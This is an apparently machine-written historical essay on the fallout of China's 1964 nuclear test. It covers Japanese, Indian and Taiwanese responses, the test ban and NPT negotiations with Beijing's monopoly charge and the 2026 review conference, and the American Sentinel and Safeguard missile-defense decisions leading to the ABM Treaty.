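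The guarantee probably did most to keep Japan's leaders from seeking a bomb, while public opinion made it dangerous for them even to discuss one. They still kept the option of building one later by developing Japan's own rockets and a large civilian nuclear industry, as Wakaizumi had recommended.

### India

India had lost a border war with China in 1962 and had no nuclear ally. But it had a plant at Trombay, near Bombay, that could separate plutonium from the used fuel of a reactor supplied by Canada. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who chaired India's Atomic Energy Commission, had overseen the construction of the plant and the reactor. According to Unredacted, American officials had wanted to sound him out in 1961 about an Indian test ahead of China's, but Rusk vetoed the idea.

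On 24 October 1964, eight days after the Chinese test, Bhabha said on Indian radio that a 10-kiloton atomic explosion would cost about $350,000. At that price, fifty bombs would cost under $20 million. He took the $350,000 figure from American estimates of the cost of nuclear explosives for civil engineering, such as digging canals. It left out the plants that made the plutonium and the aircraft or missiles needed to deliver a bomb. By comparison, the American estimate for the capacity to make one bomb a year was $50 million. Bhabha's figure nevertheless made it harder for opponents of a bomb to argue that India could not afford one.

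India's prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed building a bomb, but members of his own party were demanding one. In London that December, he sought protection abroad by raising the idea that the nuclear powers guarantee the security of countries without nuclear weapons. India belonged to neither Cold War bloc, and a purely American guarantee would have compromised that position. But a joint guarantee required Moscow to join Washington in promising to defend India against China, the Soviet Union's own ally. Soviet leaders had just refused even to discuss joint pressure on China's nuclear program. Johnson had publicly offered strong support to countries facing nuclear blackmail, but this was far less than the treaty commitment Japan had. In 1967 an envoy of Indira Gandhi, prime minister since 1966, tried again in Moscow and Washington and came home without a binding guarantee.

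Shastri also made a concession at home in late November 1964, when he told parliament that India could develop nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as tunneling. Bhabha had a small group begin design work the following year. A peaceful device poses the same basic design problem as a bomb. Shastri and Bhabha both died in January 1966. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, disliked the project, but scientists at Trombay returned to it. India refused to sign the NPT, partly because it considered the treaty discriminatory. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a plutonium device under the desert at Pokhran and called the test peaceful.

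China's test clearly helped start the explosives work, since Shastri approved it within six weeks. But India had begun the plutonium plant years earlier, and a decade passed before it tested anything. During that decade India fought two wars with Pakistan, and during the second the United States sent an aircraft carrier into the Bay of Bengal. India did not openly test weapons until 1998, when Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee justified the tests to President Bill Clinton partly by pointing to the nuclear neighbor that had attacked India in 1962. Pakistan began its weapons program in 1972, after losing a war to India. The predicted chain reaction did happen in South Asia, but slowly, and the conflict between India and Pakistan drove it at least as much as the Chinese bomb did.

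### Taiwan

Taiwan tried to build a bomb even though it had a defense treaty with the United States. After Washington turned down Chiang Kai-shek's proposals for attacking the mainland, his military research institute drew up a weapons plan in 1967. In 1969 Canada sold Taiwan a research reactor of the same general type as the one that produced India's plutonium. It began running in 1973, while Washington was improving relations with Beijing and Taiwan had growing reason to doubt American protection.

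Taiwan depended on the United States for weapons and nuclear fuel, so American officials could press it hard. In 1976 Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised not to separate plutonium, but secret work continued. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of the nuclear institute who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down the reactor. The defense treaty had not been enough to prevent the program, which ended only after years of American pressure and the help of an informant.

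### Japan's principles in 2025–26

In late 2025 Japan's government still held to the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, but the third, a ban on bringing nuclear weapons into Japan, was in doubt. Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that October, had argued earlier that the ban was hard to reconcile with relying on American nuclear weapons. In November she declined to tell parliament whether the principles would remain in a new national security strategy, which her government planned to finish by the end of 2026. In December an unnamed official in her office told reporters that Japan should have its own nuclear weapons. The government's chief spokesman responded that the principles were unchanged. Takaichi's own doubts concerned only the entry of American weapons, which Sato had secretly agreed to allow on Okinawa in an emergency.

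## Were the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty a superpower monopoly?

Washington and Moscow never agreed on action against China's nuclear program, but between 1963 and 1968 they agreed on treaties that set rules for other countries. Japan and India both had to decide whether to join these treaties, which the two superpowers had largely written. Beijing called the treaties an attempt to keep a nuclear monopoly. India later made much the same complaint, when China was already one of the countries with special rights.

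### A test ban with China in mind

Kennedy wanted to reduce fallout and slow the arms race, but he also saw the Limited Test Ban Treaty as a way to put pressure on China. According to Glenn Seaborg, Kennedy told his advisers in February 1963 that China was the whole reason for having a test ban, and that otherwise it would not be worth the fight with Congress. William Foster, Kennedy's arms control director, recalled that the president had been ready to "consider politically dangerous moves" to make China comply, as Burr and Richelson report.

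The test ban treaty could not bind China, which refused to sign it, but it could still make a Chinese test more difficult. A country's first bomb is usually easier to test above ground, and within months more than a hundred countries had renounced such tests by signing the treaty. They also promised not to encourage or take part in such tests anywhere, which ruled out Soviet help with a Chinese one. Averell Harriman thought Khrushchev shared the American aim of isolating Beijing.

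The superpowers gave up much less under the test ban than a newcomer would. They had already exploded hundreds of bombs and knew how to keep testing underground. The National Security Archive notes that the treaty helped them develop new weapons by making underground tests routine, and each carried out more tests after signing than before. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain also kept a veto over amendments. Still, people everywhere benefited from the drop in fallout, including those in countries that did not want a bomb.

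### Beijing's charges

On 31 July 1963, six days after negotiators initialed the test ban treaty, the Chinese government denounced it as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" (*Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests*, 1965). Beijing argued that the treaty's main purpose was to stop threatened countries, including China, from strengthening their defenses, while the United States remained free to make, store and use nuclear weapons. It accused Moscow of betraying the Soviet people and joining the United States against China.

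China's best evidence came from Soviet officials. The CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963) records that the Chinese quoted Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet negotiator who had rejected a similar Western proposal in August 1962. He had argued that a ban that didn't cover underground tests would give the West a one-sided military advantage. *People's Daily*, the Chinese party newspaper, added that Moscow had still seemed to oppose a partial ban in early June 1963.

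Moscow replied on 3 August that science was advancing quickly and "what was unacceptable only yesterday might prove most useful today". It did not explain why underground testing had stopped being an American advantage, but it reminded Beijing that Soviet nuclear weapons protected China. Two days later, at a conference in Hiroshima, a Chinese delegate called this claim an insult.

On 15 August the Chinese government made the quarrel over nuclear aid public. It disclosed that Moscow had "unilaterally" torn up an agreement of 15 October 1957 and refused to supply a sample atomic bomb and the data for making one. Beijing called the refusal a "presentation gift" for Khrushchev's talks with President Eisenhower in September 1959.

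Outsiders could not easily check China's account. Clemens noted in 1965 that a large Chinese delegation had reached Moscow only three days after the supposed signing. He also thought Moscow might have broken the spirit of the agreement without breaking its terms. But Moscow never specifically denied the account, and instead accused Beijing of publishing secrets about the defense of the socialist countries. Records opened since then support the main facts of China's account.

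The Chinese were less accurate in claiming that there was not "the slightest sign" of a test ban treaty in June 1959. Negotiators had been meeting in Geneva since 1958, and Moscow had cited those talks as its reason for withholding the bomb from China, a fact that would have helped Beijing's case.

The Chinese government also disclosed that on 25 August 1962 Moscow had told it about a proposal from Dean Rusk. The nuclear powers would promise not to give other countries nuclear weapons or the knowledge to make them, and those countries would promise not to make or accept them. Moscow had replied favorably to Rusk. China had answered Moscow that the Soviet Union had no right to give up nuclear weapons on China's behalf. The exchange of promises Rusk proposed became central to the NPT in 1968.

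A State Department spokesman dismissed the charge of collusion as propaganda (NZPA-Reuter, *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*). The Chinese were right about what Washington wanted, but Khrushchev had refused to help the month before. Moscow instead argued publicly against a Chinese bomb on the grounds that making even two or three would exhaust the Chinese economy (NZPA-Reuter, *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*).

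### What China proposed instead

On 2 August 1963 Premier Zhou Enlai wrote to heads of government around the world proposing a conference on complete nuclear disarmament. His letter, printed in Peking Review (1963), called on all countries to promise not to use, make, test, store, import or export nuclear weapons, and to destroy the ones they had. As first steps, they would:

- close all military bases on foreign soil and bring home nuclear weapons kept abroad
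- set up nuclear-free zones in Asia and the Pacific, Central Europe, Africa and Latin America
- stop all trade in nuclear weapons and the technical data for making them
- end all nuclear tests, including underground ones

Washington called Zhou's plan "sweeping and unrealistic", and Moscow called it propaganda. It would have required the United States to give up its worldwide network of bases, and Zhou did not explain how anyone would check that a country had destroyed its bombs. But the plan also applied to China, which would have had to cancel the test it was preparing if other governments had accepted.

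The Chinese probably did not expect that to happen. When they tested their bomb on 16 October 1964, they repeated the call for a world conference but dropped an end to all tests from the first step. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* now proposed that countries with nuclear weapons, or soon to have them, begin by promising not to use them. China still needed more tests to develop an arsenal.

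In a secret cable on 10 December 1964, the Chinese embassy in Switzerland warned that Washington might now offer to ban underground tests too. The embassy argued that the United States would lose little because it already had the data it needed, while a ban would freeze China's program at its current level. It was less sure what Moscow would do, since the Soviet Union was still behind in underground testing. If Beijing refused, Washington could accuse it of abandoning its own criticism of the 1963 treaty. Wilson Center's *China's Nuclear Test has caused the American Imperialists to Panic* (1964) shows that the diplomats still believed both superpowers wanted a monopoly, so the charge was more than a public slogan.

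China had trouble finding partners for its campaign against the test ban treaty. On 12 August 1963 Foreign Minister Chen Yi told Pakistan's ambassador that China and Pakistan should jointly expose the treaty as a "fraud", according to the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963). Pakistan signed it that month. So did the Nationalist government on Taiwan, which gave Beijing another reason to stay out. *People's Daily* wrote that signing would have led China into a "two Chinas" trap by making it appear to accept Taiwan as a separate state.

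### The Gilpatric Committee

Two weeks after the Chinese test, President Johnson asked Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, to lead a committee on the spread of nuclear weapons. American officials had not settled whether every new nuclear state would be bad for the United States. That November Rusk, who had once vetoed a proposal to encourage an Indian nuclear test, asked whether the United States should always have to be the country that faced China with nuclear weapons. He could imagine cases in which it would be useful for Japan or India to have them.

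The committee disagreed. In its report of 21 January 1965, it warned that the world was close to a "point of no return". One more nuclear state, even a friendly one, could lead others to follow and leave Washington with less influence over all of them. The members recommended a nonproliferation treaty, a complete test ban, nuclear-free zones and stronger pressure on countries considering a bomb, including allies. They also thought the United States would have to restrain its own arsenal if it wanted others to go without one.

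The Gilpatric Committee could not agree about the Multilateral Force (MLF), the proposed NATO nuclear fleet that was blocking an agreement with Moscow. Rusk called the committee's report "as explosive as a nuclear weapon", and Johnson told the members to keep it secret. If it leaked, West Germany would learn that some of Johnson's advisers were willing to put a treaty with the Soviet Union ahead of the fleet.

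The historian Francis Gavin credits the Gilpatric Committee with a major change in American policy. The committee argued for that change, but Johnson did not make a nonproliferation treaty a clear priority until 1966. By then the proposed Multilateral Force had lost most of its support in Europe, which made the choice easier.

### How two governments wrote the treaty

In December 1964 Johnson stopped pressing the allies to accept the MLF, but he would not rule it out. The draft treaty that Washington presented in August 1965 still left room for a shared European force, so Moscow rejected it. In the autumn of 1966 Rusk and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, worked out a compromise under which nuclear states would not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient.

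This met Moscow's main demand by ending any prospect of West Germany sharing ownership of a nuclear fleet. American weapons could stay in West Germany as long as Americans controlled them, and Washington could still consult its allies about their use. In December 1966 NATO gave the Germans a voice in nuclear planning by setting up a committee for these consultations, which later became the Nuclear Planning Group.

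*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons. This vulnerability may help explain why both wanted to limit the number of nuclear states. But Moscow had responded favorably to Rusk's outline in 1962, when the Soviet Union was still far behind in long-range missiles. The dispute over West Germany better explains the four-year delay.

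On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented separate but identical drafts to the disarmament committee they co-chaired in Geneva. China had no seat on it, and France left its seat empty. The other members did change the text. The August drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and Mexico and others won a separate article on it. The drafts also set no end date, whereas the final treaty ran for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. But the superpowers refused a timetable for giving up their own weapons.

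The UN General Assembly endorsed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. It came into force in 1970 and now has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

### The bargain and the cutoff date

The treaty divides its members into two groups with different duties.

| Subject | Recognized nuclear states | Other members |
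|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | May keep them, but must not transfer them or help non-nuclear states build them | Must not make or acquire them |
| Inspection | None required | Must accept international checks on their nuclear material |
| Civilian nuclear energy | Have a right to it and should help others develop it | Have the same right |
| Disarmament | Must negotiate in good faith | Must negotiate in good faith |

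Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The drafters chose a date that had already passed, so no government could qualify by rushing to test a bomb. They also named no country. Five countries met the condition, including China, which had carried out five tests by that date.

China therefore counted as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it had not helped write the treaty and did not sign it. It could join later and keep its weapons. Until then it had none of the treaty's duties, including the duty not to help other countries build a bomb. India did not test a device until 1974, so it could join only by giving up nuclear weapons.

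### India's complaint

India had taken part in the Geneva negotiations and did not at first reject a treaty. In 1965 it wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to spread their weapons or use them against countries that had none. It also asked for UN protection for threatened countries and real progress toward disarmament, including a complete test ban. In return, other countries would renounce nuclear weapons. That November the UN General Assembly called for a treaty with an "acceptable balance" of duties between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

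V. C. Trivedi, India's negotiator in Geneva, argued that the treaty drafts ignored the largest increase in nuclear weapons, which was in the existing arsenals. He also objected to the ban on explosions for civil engineering. In May 1967 he said that countries might tolerate "apartheid" in nuclear weapons, but not in peaceful atomic development. His argument about civil engineering now looks weak, because a device for digging a canal can also serve as a bomb and nobody found a practical use for one. He was right about the arsenals. The world had nearly 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty opened for signature and about 70,000 in 1986.

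India also doubted that anyone would protect it from China. In June 1968 it abstained on a UN Security Council resolution that welcomed promises by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to seek immediate help for any non-nuclear treaty member threatened with nuclear weapons. Any permanent member could veto such help, so once Beijing took over the permanent seat from Taiwan in 1971, China could block help for a country it had threatened.

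India repeated its complaint during negotiations on a complete test ban in 1996. Hinman's *Call for nuclear test ban treaty*, an article in an Australian activist newspaper, reports that India accused the United States, France and Britain of pressing poorer countries to sign while refusing to set a date for destroying their own weapons. China tested a bomb on 29 July, announced that it would stop testing from the next day, and signed the treaty in September, but India refused to sign. The Chinese Foreign Ministry points out that China was the second country to sign, after the United States.

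In 1998 India tested nuclear weapons openly. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, defended the tests that year in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, "Against Nuclear Apartheid". He argued that the members of the NPT had made the inequality permanent in 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely. He asked why nuclear weapons would be bad for India's security if they were good for the security of five other countries. He added that the United States protected countries in NATO and other alliances, while India had no such protection and two hostile neighbors, China and Pakistan, and that China had helped Pakistan's nuclear program.

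The comparison with apartheid fits in one respect, because a country that missed the cutoff can never become a recognized nuclear state, however well it behaves. But South Africa's government imposed apartheid on people who had no vote. Countries choose whether to join the NPT, though some do so under pressure, and they may leave on three months' notice.

Singh also had two conflicting aims. He wanted the nuclear powers to disarm, and he wanted India to have the same rights as them until they did. India gained some of those rights in 2008, when the main suppliers of nuclear technology agreed to trade with it even though it had not signed the treaty. A smaller country would have found it much harder to win that exception.

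### What did the other countries gain?

Defenders of the NPT point to the many countries that have not acquired nuclear weapons. In March 1963 Kennedy feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

The treaty was not the only reason fewer countries built nuclear weapons than Kennedy had feared. He was thinking mainly of countries that would be able to build a bomb, and many of them might never have wanted one. In Japan, the American security guarantee probably mattered more than the treaty. Taiwan joined the treaty and still started a secret weapons program. But inspections made such programs harder to hide, and governments that wanted to stop one could point to the country's promise not to build nuclear weapons.

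Non-nuclear countries also gain from each other's restraint. Five countries with nuclear weapons form ten pairs that could threaten each other with them, and twenty would form 190. Most of these pairs would not be enemies, but a country without a bomb has good reason to want its neighbors to go without one too. It benefits from their restraint whatever Washington and Moscow's motives were in writing the treaty. India gained little, because China already had the bomb and Pakistan stayed outside the treaty.

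The nuclear states' record is hardest to defend on disarmament. They promised only to negotiate in good faith, although the International Court of Justice said in a 1996 opinion that they must also conclude the negotiations. The world now has about 12,000 warheads, far fewer than at the peak. Most of the cuts came from the end of the Cold War and agreements between Washington and Moscow, and none of the five recognized nuclear states has given up its weapons.

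### Why China joined

China joined the NPT in March 1992, more than 27 years after its first test. By then it had little reason to stay outside, since the treaty allowed it to keep its arsenal and would help restrain Japan, Taiwan and the two Koreas. In 1984 it had already joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the treaty's inspections.

The timing of China's decision to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty had more to do with diplomacy. After its army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, the Chinese government was isolated and wanted to improve its reputation. Western governments were also complaining about its nuclear and missile exports. In June 1991 France, the other recognized nuclear state outside the treaty, announced that it would join. China did the same in August, and so avoided being the only one of the five recognized nuclear states still outside.

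When Beijing joined the NPT, it declared that Taiwan's earlier signature in the name of China was illegal and void. This dealt with the "two Chinas" problem it had complained of in 1963. It still called for complete nuclear disarmament, but the unequal rules now worked in its favor. Joining does not prove that its old accusation was insincere, because in 1963 it had objected to rules that might leave China without a bomb, and the NPT let China keep the weapons it had since built.

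### The charge after the 2026 review conference

The charge of monopoly describes the rules better than their results. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the NPT, which gives five countries a legal right to nuclear weapons that no other member can obtain. But the two superpowers failed to keep China from testing and then had to include it among the five, and four more countries now have nuclear weapons outside the treaty. The rules survived partly because many governments without nuclear weapons found them useful.

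Those governments have become less satisfied with the bargain. The members meet every five years to review the treaty, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. Kimball writes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) that countries still support the treaty in words but have been weak in carrying out their commitments. The conference president, Đỗ Hùng Việt of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

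The immediate cause was a dispute over Iran, a treaty member without nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) explains that countries could not agree on a paragraph saying that Iran had violated its obligations and could never acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) attributes the failure to American insistence on mentioning Iran's program, and also criticizes all five recognized nuclear states for inflexibility.

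The conference works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. This prevents the five from imposing a text on the rest, but it also lets them refuse new commitments on their own weapons. When Việt asked for at least an agreement on improving the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

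## Why did the United States plan a missile defense against China?

On 18 September 1967, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara gave a speech to newspaper editors in San Francisco. He spent most of it arguing against building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which uses radars and interceptors to destroy incoming warheads. If the United States tried to shield its cities from Soviet missiles, he said, the Soviet Union would build enough new ones to get through, and both countries would have spent billions for nothing. But he then announced that the United States would build a light ABM system directed at China. In November he named it Sentinel, according to the LBJ Library (2025).

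China had no missile that could reach the United States. The nuclear-armed missile it tested in October 1966 had a range of about 400 miles. McNamara seemed uneasy about his decision. He warned of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons programs and said that people would press to expand the light system into a heavy one against the Soviet Union.

On 2 August, McNamara told Walt Rostow, by then Johnson's national security adviser, that he had drafted a speech announcing a thin missile defense system against China. Rostow (1967), *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, records the call. Some reporters were therefore wrong to think the president had overruled McNamara at the last minute. Morton Halperin, then a Pentagon official, recalls their view in Brookings' *The ABM Puzzle* (2006), the opening chapter of his book about such decisions.

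### What a light system could stop

The Army had designed two interceptors, both with nuclear warheads. Spartan would fly more than 400 nautical miles and destroy warheads above the atmosphere with X-rays. About a dozen Spartan batteries could give the whole country some protection. Sprint, the last line of defense, had a range of 25 miles and could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds, so its crews could wait until the air had slowed the lightweight decoys and exposed the real warheads. Late in 1966, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* described a light system of 480 Spartans and 455 Sprints that would cost about $4 billion.

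This example uses invented odds to show what 480 long-range interceptors might do. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target and can reach any target. If China fires 25 missiles with one warhead each, the defenders can send four interceptors at each warhead. The chance that all four miss is 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625, so the chance that at least one of the 25 warheads gets through is about 4 percent. For 75 warheads, it is about 11 percent.

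If the Soviet Union fires 1,000 warheads, the 480 interceptors stop 384 and the other 616 get through. Moscow could offset that loss by adding 384 warheads. Decoys would help any attacker. If each of the 25 Chinese missiles also released twenty convincing decoys, the 480 interceptors would face 525 objects.

McNamara's own estimates followed the same pattern. They assumed that the system worked well and that the Soviet Union built nothing in response.

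| Attack in the 1970s | American deaths without a defense | American deaths with the light defense |
|---|---|---|
| 25 Chinese missiles | 5 million | 0 |
| 75 Chinese missiles | 10 million | 1 million |
| Soviet first strike | 100 million | 85 million |
| Soviet retaliation after an American first strike | 80 million | 65 million |

A heavier system protecting 25 cities could cut the deaths from a Soviet first strike to 15 million if Moscow did not react, an assumption McNamara called "most unrealistic". If Moscow added 200 mobile missiles, deaths would rise again to 90 million.

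### The case for a defense against China and its critics

McNamara told the editors that China might have its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in the early 1970s and a modest force by the middle of the decade. He thought a Chinese attack would be suicidal but that Beijing might miscalculate. The system would also show Asian governments that Washington meant to protect them from Chinese nuclear threats, giving them less reason to build their own bombs. FAS's *SALT 1* lists protection against an accidental launch as another official reason.

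Scientists advising the government had already rejected much of this argument. In 1965 a White House panel under the physicist Marvin Goldberger reviewed an earlier plan for a defense against China. According to *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000), the panel pointed out that China might focus on submarine-launched or cruise missiles instead of ICBMs, and that the United States could destroy the few ICBMs China was likely to have before they were launched. The panel also worried that allies overseas would think the Americans were abandoning them for a "Fortress America", the opposite of the reassurance McNamara later promised. In January 1967 Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, told President Johnson that ordinary deterrence was enough for China, according to the minutes in *POTUS ABM Mtg JAN 1967*.

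Even Rostow, who was helping to prepare the announcement, told Johnson there was "no reason for panic". He noted that China already had nuclear devices it could drop from aircraft and had not used them. It had also behaved cautiously in the crises over the offshore islands, in its fighting with India and in Vietnam.

In a 1970 review for the National Security Council, some officials gave a different reason for building the system. They argued that a working defense would let the United States take actions in Asia against a nuclear-armed China that it would otherwise consider too dangerous. This was a better argument than the one about an irrational attack, because it answered George Rathjens's 1964 point that even a few Chinese missiles might make a president hesitate. But it depended on the president trusting the system to protect several American cities, and the same review warned that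 China could use decoys to get a warhead through.

China's ICBM also took much longer to arrive than Washington expected. Before China's missile test of October 1966, American analysts had predicted that it would not have an ICBM until the mid-1970s, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. After the test, McNamara thought China could have its first one in the early 1970s, and the State Department was still giving South Korea that date in July 1968. China first tested an ICBM over its full range in May 1980, a year before the first ones entered service. Under McNamara's schedule, the light system would have been finished in October 1973, about eight years before China had ICBMs in service. According to Burr, China's progress was slow partly because the Cultural Revolution had disrupted scientific work, which State Department analysts noticed at the time.

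Rostow wrote that McNamara had "some reservation" about the forecast dates in his own speech but would essentially accept them.

### Why Johnson decided in 1967

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had been asking for a much larger system that would protect 25 cities against a Soviet attack. The Soviet Union was building an ABM system around Moscow, and in 1966 Congress voted about $168 million to prepare for production of an American one, though the administration had not requested the money. McNamara told Johnson that Congress might "crucify" him for opposing a full system, according to a summary by the State Department's Office of the Historian. In January 1967 Johnson asked Congress for money to build an ABM system but put off construction while he tried to negotiate limits with Moscow.

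McNamara's best opportunity came in June, when he met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey. Over lunch on the 25th he explained why missile defenses were destabilizing. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused", and he did not agree to talks. In August Ambassador Dobrynin told the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, that the large audience had inhibited McNamara and that he should have spoken to Kosygin alone. Thompson suggested that both countries were "in the same boat" in wanting a defense against a Chinese attack, and Dobrynin agreed, according to Thompson's letter in the National Security Archive.

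The failure at Glassboro left Johnson with no reason to wait, but the plan for a defense against China predated it. The University of Toronto's *12 June 1967* shows that Canadian diplomats in Washington reported on 12 June, almost two weeks before the lunch at Glassboro, that such a system was coming. Johnson also faced an election in 1968, and Republicans were preparing to accuse him of letting an "ABM gap" open with the Soviet Union.

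A light system aimed at China suited both sides in Washington. McNamara could say it did not threaten the Soviet deterrent, while the Joint Chiefs could hope to expand it. The Chiefs and Senator Richard Russell, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, soon publicly described it as the start of a large defense against the Soviet Union. Halperin adds that early construction looked the same as it would have for a large system. *Rationalizing ABM in the 1960s* compares four explanations for the reasons officials gave for the American systems and concludes that each president chose the reason that suited his domestic political needs.

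That conclusion is persuasive about the timing, but McNamara did not invent the Chinese threat at the last minute to satisfy Congress. In his memorandum of late 1966 he had already recommended a light system against China, accidents and nuclear blackmail, which would also protect some American missile silos. He thought it "may be worth its cost", though none of these purposes justified a crash program. He might well have taken the proposal no further if Congress and the Chiefs had not been pressing for a larger system.

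### How the system looked from Moscow

A Soviet planner could see Sentinel as a threat even if McNamara was sincere about China, because the Soviet Union might have to retaliate with only a small part of its force. Suppose the Soviet Union has 1,000 missiles and an American first strike destroys 950. The remaining 50 are about as many as the light system was designed to handle. With the invented odds used earlier, the chance that at least one gets through is about 8 percent. Sentinel could therefore be very effective against the surviving missiles, even though it could do little against the whole Soviet force.

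McNamara did not think the light system would leave the Soviet Union so weak. He estimated that Soviet retaliation would still kill 65 million Americans. But the heavier version could reduce that to 15 million if Moscow did not respond to its deployment, so Soviet planners had good reason to care whether the United States would expand the light system. When formal arms talks began in November 1969, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, warned that a light system could in time "evolve into a system facilitating a first strike".

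American planners had already reacted in much the same way to a Soviet defense. In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was installing a new system, which the Americans called Tallinn, across its northwestern approaches. Intelligence analysts could not agree whether it was meant to stop bombers or missiles. McNamara planned for the worse case and sped up work on missiles with several warheads each, partly to get through Soviet defenses. Further intelligence showed that Tallinn was too weak to pose a major threat to American retaliation.

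It is harder to show that Sentinel made the Soviet Union build more weapons. The Soviets had sped up their ICBM program before McNamara's speech. Katzenbach had predicted in *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Katzenbach to the President’s Special Assistant* that announcing an American system would encourage the Soviet Union to build a full-scale defense of its own. But CIA analysts reported in August 1970 that the Soviets had significantly cut back their plans for defending Moscow, probably because a determined attack could overwhelm the system. Soviet concern about Sentinel and its successor is much clearer in the negotiations than in the size of the Soviet arsenal.

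### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

Residents around Boston and Chicago soon protested Sentinel because Army engineers planned to put some of its nuclear-armed interceptors near large cities. Richard Nixon ordered a review after becoming president in January 1969. In March he announced a modified system, later called Safeguard, with 12 planned sites. It would protect missile silos and bomber bases against the Soviet Union and also give the whole country some protection against a small Chinese attack.

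Much of the equipment was the same, but Nixon could now choose how to justify it. Kissinger (1969), in *Modified Sentinel System*, told him that probably no feature of the new plan existed solely because of China, and that they could present the defense against China as the main purpose or as an extra. Kissinger advised against emphasizing it, because that would provide an argument for expanding the system and make the system harder to give up in a deal with Moscow. Nixon's handwritten notes concerned the Soviet Union, which he thought had "closed the gap" in nuclear strength. Nixon still spoke about China in public more than Kissinger may have liked.

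In August 1969 Vice President Spiro Agnew had to break a tie in the Senate over Safeguard. In January 1970 Laurence Lynn, one of Kissinger's aides, warned that "too much hammering" on the Chinese threat to justify the system could damage the administration's attempts to talk to Beijing and cause panic in Asia. That year Congress agreed to pay only for sites protecting missile silos.

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Each country promised not to build a defense of its whole territory. Each could have two sites, one around its capital and one at a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. In 1974 the two countries reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept the one around Moscow. The United States finished its site in North Dakota in 1975, and Congress closed it within months.

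The ABM Treaty limited defenses against missiles from any country, so the two governments gave up a nationwide defense against China to reassure each other. Kissinger had not expected this. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) quotes his advice of January 1970 that Moscow probably wanted a limited system to protect it against other countries. Nixon was even surer of it. Both superpowers also promised not to transfer ABM systems to other states, which ruled out giving one to an ally such as Japan. China took no part in the talks but gained from the result. When its ICBMs finally entered service, the United States had no missile defense, and the Soviet Union's protected only the area around its capital.

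### Could limits have kept the two purposes apart?

Supporters of a light system could argue that the United States could build one that Moscow would recognize as too small to be a threat. Interceptors are of little use without large radars, which take years to build and are easy to photograph from satellites. If Washington built too few radars for a heavy system, or put them in the wrong places for one, Moscow would have plenty of warning before Washington could expand the system.

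Kissinger made a similar argument to Nixon in 1969. A radar more than about 50 miles from a city could not control the Sprint missiles needed to defend it, so turning a system located away from cities into a heavy one would require a major investment in new radars. He thought the Soviets would judge the system more by what they learned of its design than by what the administration said. For example, they would notice that the plan no longer included sites near New York, Chicago and Salt Lake City.

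His proposal had a political weakness. Some of the Joint Chiefs supported the system because they hoped to expand it, and he expected them to oppose remote sites. But if the sites stayed close to cities, critics in Congress would not believe a promise to keep the system small.

Spartan's long range caused another difficulty, because a site built to defend missile silos could also protect a large area around them. In July 1971 Semenov called the American silo defenses the "nucleus of an area defense system". The ABM Treaty dealt with this by limiting radars as well as interceptors. New early-warning radars, for example, had to stand at the edge of a country's territory and face outward, where they would be less useful for guiding a nationwide defense. The treaty is good evidence that such limits can help rivals tolerate each other's small defenses. But the defenses it allowed were local, so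 the treaty doesn't show that Moscow would have tolerated a thin shield over the whole United States.

In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to build a nationwide defense against countries such as North Korea. Washington said the system was not directed at China. Beijing, which had about 20 ICBMs when the plan took shape, worried that a system built to stop a few North Korean missiles could grow to stop Chinese ones too.

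## How did China turn from a target into an American partner?

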